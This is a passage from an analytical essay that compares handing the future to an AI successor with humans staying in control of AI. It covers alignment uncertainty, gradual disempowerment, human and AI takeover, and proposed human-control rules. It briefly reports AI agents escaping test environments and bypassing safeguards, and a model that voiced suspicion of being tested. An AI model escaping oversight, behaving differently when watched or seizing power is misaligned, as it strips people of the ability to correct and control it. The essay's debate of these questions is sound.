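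Most moral views give at least some weight to people alive now, and the choice between E and S greatly affects their interests. Barnett writes that AI killing everyone would not be far worse than billions of people dying of old age over several decades. That comparison suits a debate about delaying AI, but not one about succession. A forty-year-old killed by AI would lose about forty years of life relative to a future in which humanity had no help from AI, but might lose centuries relative to one in which it did.

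AI succession would not necessarily kill anyone, and a kind successor might look after people alive now better than any human government has. But those people would depend on its kindness for the rest of their lives, and they could lose everything if the successor stopped being kind.

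## Whether humans would stay in charge

People who depend on a successor's kindness are in a weak position, but people who try to direct powerful AI could end up in the same position. A successionist can therefore object that humanity staying in charge with AI's help is only a hope. If human control would collapse within a few years anyway, the choice is between a successor that people prepare carefully and one they get by accident.

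*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* comes close to this view. It calls solving alignment Phase 1. In Phase 2, humans have to keep effective control even though AI is better than them at nearly everything. The essay identifies no good plan for Phase 2. People could instead plan for a future they don't control and try to make it good. The essay describes this as possible but very hard, and predicts that an unplanned loss of control would go even worse.

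Human control could fail because the AI isn't aligned, because humans gradually lose influence, or because a few humans use AI to seize power from everyone else.

### Whether the AI would be aligned

Nobody knows how to guarantee alignment. De Zoete and Burnikell, who direct the British government's AI research body, wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that there are "no known methods for ensuring" that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026). They also see no reliable evidence that current techniques can make more capable systems safe. Earlier that month, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the most capable models are advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks. The committee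 mentioned AI agents that had escaped from test environments and bypassed safeguards.

Developers sound less worried about particular models. In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. But compared with other recent Claude models, it more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic and the institute could both be right, since a model can be fairly safe today while nobody has a method that will work on a much stronger one.

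These problems are at least as bad for succession, which also requires developers to be able to shape an AI's values. If they failed, they couldn't switch the AI off after a handoff. Companies also use AI to develop new models, so a flaw in one generation's values could pass to the next before anyone noticed.

### Losing influence without a coup

AI systems could do what their users ask and still leave humanity with little say. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People deliberately steer them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. Economies, cultures and states also depend on people's work, which limits how badly they can neglect people. If AI did the work instead, that dependence would end, and people would also find it harder to steer them deliberately.

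In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to paying for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI replaced workers, most people would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to those that didn't. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

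Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, an idea might thrive no matter how much it harmed humans.

Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. States funded by oil revenue have less reason to listen to their citizens than states funded by taxes. A government that got its money from AI companies and used AI for policing might have even less reason to listen to them.

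Kulveit and colleagues point out that taxing AI to pay everyone an income, the obvious remedy, would leave people dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this process, and that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions won't be enough.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts much of this but doubts that it would disempower *everybody*. When wages disappear, the income goes to whoever owns the capital, and the owners will be human unless people let AI systems own property. Even if AI systems did earn wages, humans could tax them heavily. The few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies could also ask truthful AI what was likely to happen. If they were about to lose power, it would warn them, and they would have strong reason to act. The essay guesses that a future in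 which all humans lose power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

An aligned AI's warning helps people only if they can act on it. Suppose two rival companies each ask an aligned AI for help. One wants as much power as possible. The other wants the same, provided its directors stay in charge. If that condition puts the second company at a large disadvantage, the first company wins. The second company's directors may know why they will lose but be unable to prevent it without an agreement that binds both companies. According to the essay, such agreements would be fairly easy because there would be few parties, they would deal with each other repeatedly, and governments could regulate the companies.

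Whether humans stay in charge depends a lot on how much their control slows a company down. If directors set goals and review the results once a month, AI can do everything in between at full speed, and the company may be held back very little. If they insist on discussing each decision, the company will probably lose to competitors that let AI decide.

Advice can also transfer power by itself. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an AI that can only talk to a person. Each time the person follows its advice, its later advice carries more weight. Suppose an AI's advice settles 20% of a politician's decisions, and every year she hands over a tenth of the decisions she still makes herself. After ten years, the advice settles 72% of them, though she could have ignored it at any time. That may be fine if the adviser is good, but if it ever stops being good, she will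 have had little practice at deciding alone.

People's AI advisers would also differ in power. A large company could afford far more AI than its customers, and its AI systems would all work for the same side. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) found that an AI assistant can reduce a bystander's influence just by helping its own user. More capable assistants did not always do this more, and the effect varied greatly with the assistant's objective. Designers could therefore reduce the effect by choosing a different objective, if their customers cared about bystanders.

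Humans with truthful, aligned AI could all lose power only if a great many of them ignored warnings or failed to cooperate. It is much easier to imagine *most* people losing power while a few keep it.

### A few humans in control

If a dictator ruled with loyal AI, a human would still have the final say, but few people who favour AI-empowered humanity have this in mind. Past dictators needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might turn against them, and AI could remove that check by replacing these people.

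Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking it would be worse for a person to seize the world than for an AI to do it. Developers reward AI for kindness and honesty, whereas evolution often favoured selfishness in humans. People willing to take over the world are likely to be unusually callous and self-obsessed, and some would enjoy cruelty or revenge. An AI capable of taking over would also be less likely to make disastrous mistakes, although a dictator who took AI advice could avoid those too.

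Davidson also gives reasons on the other side. We know roughly what humans enjoy and value, but future AI could value almost anything. Developers may train future systems mainly on automated tasks that reward productivity, with much less training in kindness. And if an AI seizes power, part of its training has failed. He thinks the failure would mainly be in its training to cooperate and accept correction, so he lowers his opinion of its other values only moderately. If he is right, good and bad systems differ less in their willingness to seize power than they do in the invented example of 200 AI projects, so a takeover is weaker evidence of bad values.

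Davidson compares two takeovers, so even if he is right, his comparison doesn't show that a deliberate handoff would be better than ordinary human control. It does show, though, that "humans stay in charge" is a poor measure of success if a dictator would satisfy it.

A successionist could use his argument to recommend a quick handoff, before any human can seize power. But whoever controlled the leading AI company at that moment would have the most influence over the successor's design, and a would-be dictator could design one that served him. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping access to the best AI open to many parties. These measures would protect a later handoff as well as continued human control. The paper warns that some of them have to come early, because it is hard to get someone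 who already has all the power to agree to share it.

### How failure changes the comparison

Suppose that AI-empowered humanity is worth 70 if it succeeds, that a good successor is worth 100, and that a failure of either is worth 20. These numbers are invented. If AI-empowered humanity succeeds with probability p, then:

Value of AI-empowered humanity = 20 + 50p

If a deliberate successor turns out well half the time, succession is worth 60, and AI-empowered humanity is better only if p is above 0.8. That looks hard to achieve, because there are three different ways to fail.

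But the calculation treats the two chances as if they had nothing to do with each other. Suppose instead that both futures need alignment to work, which it does with probability a, and that otherwise both are worth 20. Even when it works, the builders of a successor still have to decide what it should be like. Let g be the probability that they choose a good one. Then:

Value of AI-empowered humanity = 20 + 50a

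Value of succession = 20 + 80ag

AI-empowered humanity is better whenever g is below 50/80, or 62.5%. As long as a is above zero, its value doesn't affect which future is better. The table shows the values when g is 50%.

| Chance that alignment works | AI-empowered humanity | Succession |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65 | 56 |
| 50% | 45 | 40 |
| 10% | 25 | 24 |

A lower chance of solving alignment makes both futures look worse and narrows the gap between them, but it doesn't change which one looks better. Someone who gives alignment a 50% chance and a good successor a 50% chance is assuming that builders who solve alignment will always choose a good successor. If alignment has only a 30% chance, a good successor can't have a 50% chance.

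The fact that a cancels matters more than the figures, which anyone can dispute. If a good successor were worth 200, the threshold for g would fall from 62.5% to 28%. If failure were worth 0, the threshold would rise to 70%. If AI-empowered humanity had an even chance of later finding and installing a good successor, its success would be worth 85 on average and the threshold would be about 81%. In each case a still cancels, so the AI Security Institute's warning is no reason to prefer succession to human control. Successionists need a different argument, such as one about what builders would choose or how much better a good successor would be.

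Successionists could argue that a successor might turn out well even if alignment failed. Faggella seems to believe this, and Christiano thought that building a good successor might be easier than alignment. If a and g are both 50%, succession comes out ahead once a successor has more than a 12.5% chance of being good without alignment. That threshold isn't high, so a successionist who could show that intelligent minds tend to become good would have a strong case.

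They could also point to gradual disempowerment and human dictators, which can ruin AI-empowered humanity even after alignment has worked. If humans keep control with probability h once AI is aligned, the threshold for g falls to 62.5% of h. The threshold is 50% when h is 80%, and about 31% when h is 50%. These dangers are therefore better arguments for succession than misalignment is. But some of them would affect succession too, because a dictator who took over before the handoff could prevent or corrupt it.

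### Whether human direction could last

Even after an excellent start, humans might eventually lose control. Sutton expects the most intelligent things around to gain resources and power over time. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* explains in more detail how this could happen, assuming that AI systems are fairly nice, defences against dangerous ones work, and Earth gets special protection. Even under those assumptions, it tentatively guesses that most biological humans would die or die out within 10 to 80 years.

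Evolution among digital minds would threaten human control. People and AI systems can copy and modify these minds, and at least a few of them will want to grab as many resources as they can. Their descendants will want the same, and will come to own more than everyone else's descendants. This may do little harm while the solar system has plenty of unclaimed matter. Once it runs out, the greediest minds will want what others have, and humans will be far too slow to defend themselves. Digital minds could also go through hundreds or thousands of years of change in one calendar year, so even if the first generations were nice, later ones might not be.

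Humans might be too slow to stay in charge even without hostile rivals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the last century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. According to the paper, AI advisers would help a good deal, but human brains and institutional timetables would still slow decisions down.

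These arguments show that AI could become very powerful. Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that this doesn't show that humans would be disempowered, because AI could gain power without humans losing theirs. An investment manager may know far more than her clients and make thousands of trades without asking them, but the money is still theirs and they can sack her. However, her clients have courts and police to enforce their rights, and in a world run by AI, the courts and police might be AI too. So the comparison works only if the AI enforcing people's rights is also aligned.

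For humans to stay in charge indefinitely, the yearly risk of losing control has to keep falling. If that risk is 1%, they have only a 37% chance of keeping control for a century. Cutting it to 0.1% raises the chance to 90%, but the chance of keeping control for a thousand years is still only 37%. Humans would have to keep finding ways to reduce the risk, presumably with AI's help.

A successor would need to do the same. The evolutionary argument applies whoever is in charge when the grabby minds appear, and a wise, compassionate successor could lose to them just as humans could. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* concludes that only something very powerful, with very good judgement, could prevent this permanently. Perhaps AI would do that job better without humans, whom an enemy could deceive or bribe. But people who think that nothing can withstand competition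 have no reason to expect Faggella's flame to survive it either.

Human direction could also be worth having even if it didn't last forever. If people stayed in charge for a century, they could choose the aims of the probes they send to other galaxies and compare possible successors before installing one. In only two years, they could do little more than try to choose a successor well, and AI-empowered humanity would hardly be a separate future from AI succession.

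### When change counts as failure

Suppose that over 300 years most people upload their minds, extend them and merge them with AI, until nobody making important decisions resembles a person alive today. Whether human control has ended or succeeded depends on how this came about. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* defines the future of humanity broadly enough to include minds that were never human, as long as they develop from modern human civilisation. The definition excludes sufficiently alien AI unless people within that future properly understand it and, on reflection, endorse it as a good part of their future.

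Consent is an obvious test of whether a change belongs to AI-empowered humanity. People should understand what they are agreeing to and be able to refuse without becoming poor or powerless. Someone who would lose their job for refusing to upload has little choice. A very persuasive AI could also get people to agree to almost anything, so it matters whether they would still agree after hearing the other side from an AI with no stake in their decision.

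Reversibility is easier to check. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls people permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and will never again have a realistic way to restore it. By this standard, letting AI run most things isn't a failure in itself, but a legal right to take back control isn't enough if nobody can use it. The test can't be absolute, though, because many good changes, such as learning to read, are irreversible.

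Values are continuous if the new minds still care about what people care about now, or at least changed their views for reasons that people could appreciate. This test shouldn't require values to stay the same, since the abolition of slavery would have appalled many people a few centuries earlier. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* recalls how the economist Robin Hanson answers people who are horrified by strange posthuman futures by asking, "so… you're against anything ever changing?" They can reply that they object to some causes of change. Abolitionists gave arguments, and many slaves and former slaves described what had been done to them. But if minds that care only about growth outbreed the rest, values change without anyone learning anything.

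The tests can disagree:

| Change | Consent | Reversible | Continuity of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| People upload their minds and can return to biological bodies | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Well-informed people agree to hand over power for good | Yes | No | If they chose well |
| A manipulative AI talks people into giving up power | No | Perhaps | Doubtful |
| AI-run companies come to own nearly everything, though nobody chose this | No | Probably not | Doubtful |

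Uploading by choice is an outcome of AI-empowered humanity. So is a permanent handoff that people agree to after careful study, even though it leads to succession. Such a handoff needs much better evidence than a reversible change, because nobody could correct a mistake afterwards. The other two cases are failures, even if the results are pleasant.

Supporters of human direction could abuse these tests by crediting human direction with every good outcome and blaming every bad one on something else. To avoid this, they have to apply the tests to how a change comes about, before they know how it turns out. Some futures that pass the tests will be bad, because free and well-informed people can still choose badly.

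### Rules that humans must keep control

By late 2026, some governments and companies wanted to make human control a rule. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that on 30 November Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control of AI. Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact". Under the proposal, people could tell when AI was going wrong and step in, developers would disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts would check their work, and the public could be confident that AI was a force for good.

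Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The company's models would have to accept shutdown and would have to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

These proposals describe what people want from AI, but developers still have no reliable way to deliver it. Governments may not be able to step in either, since the Commons committee says British law lacks a power to stop dangerous AI.

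A rule that humans must always stay in charge, taken literally, would forbid even a handoff to AI that everyone had studied for centuries and wanted. That is a problem for anyone who values keeping options open. The rule is much easier to defend for the present, because nobody can yet tell whether an AI is fit to take over. Governments could let people change it later but set a high bar, such as large majorities in several votes held decades apart.
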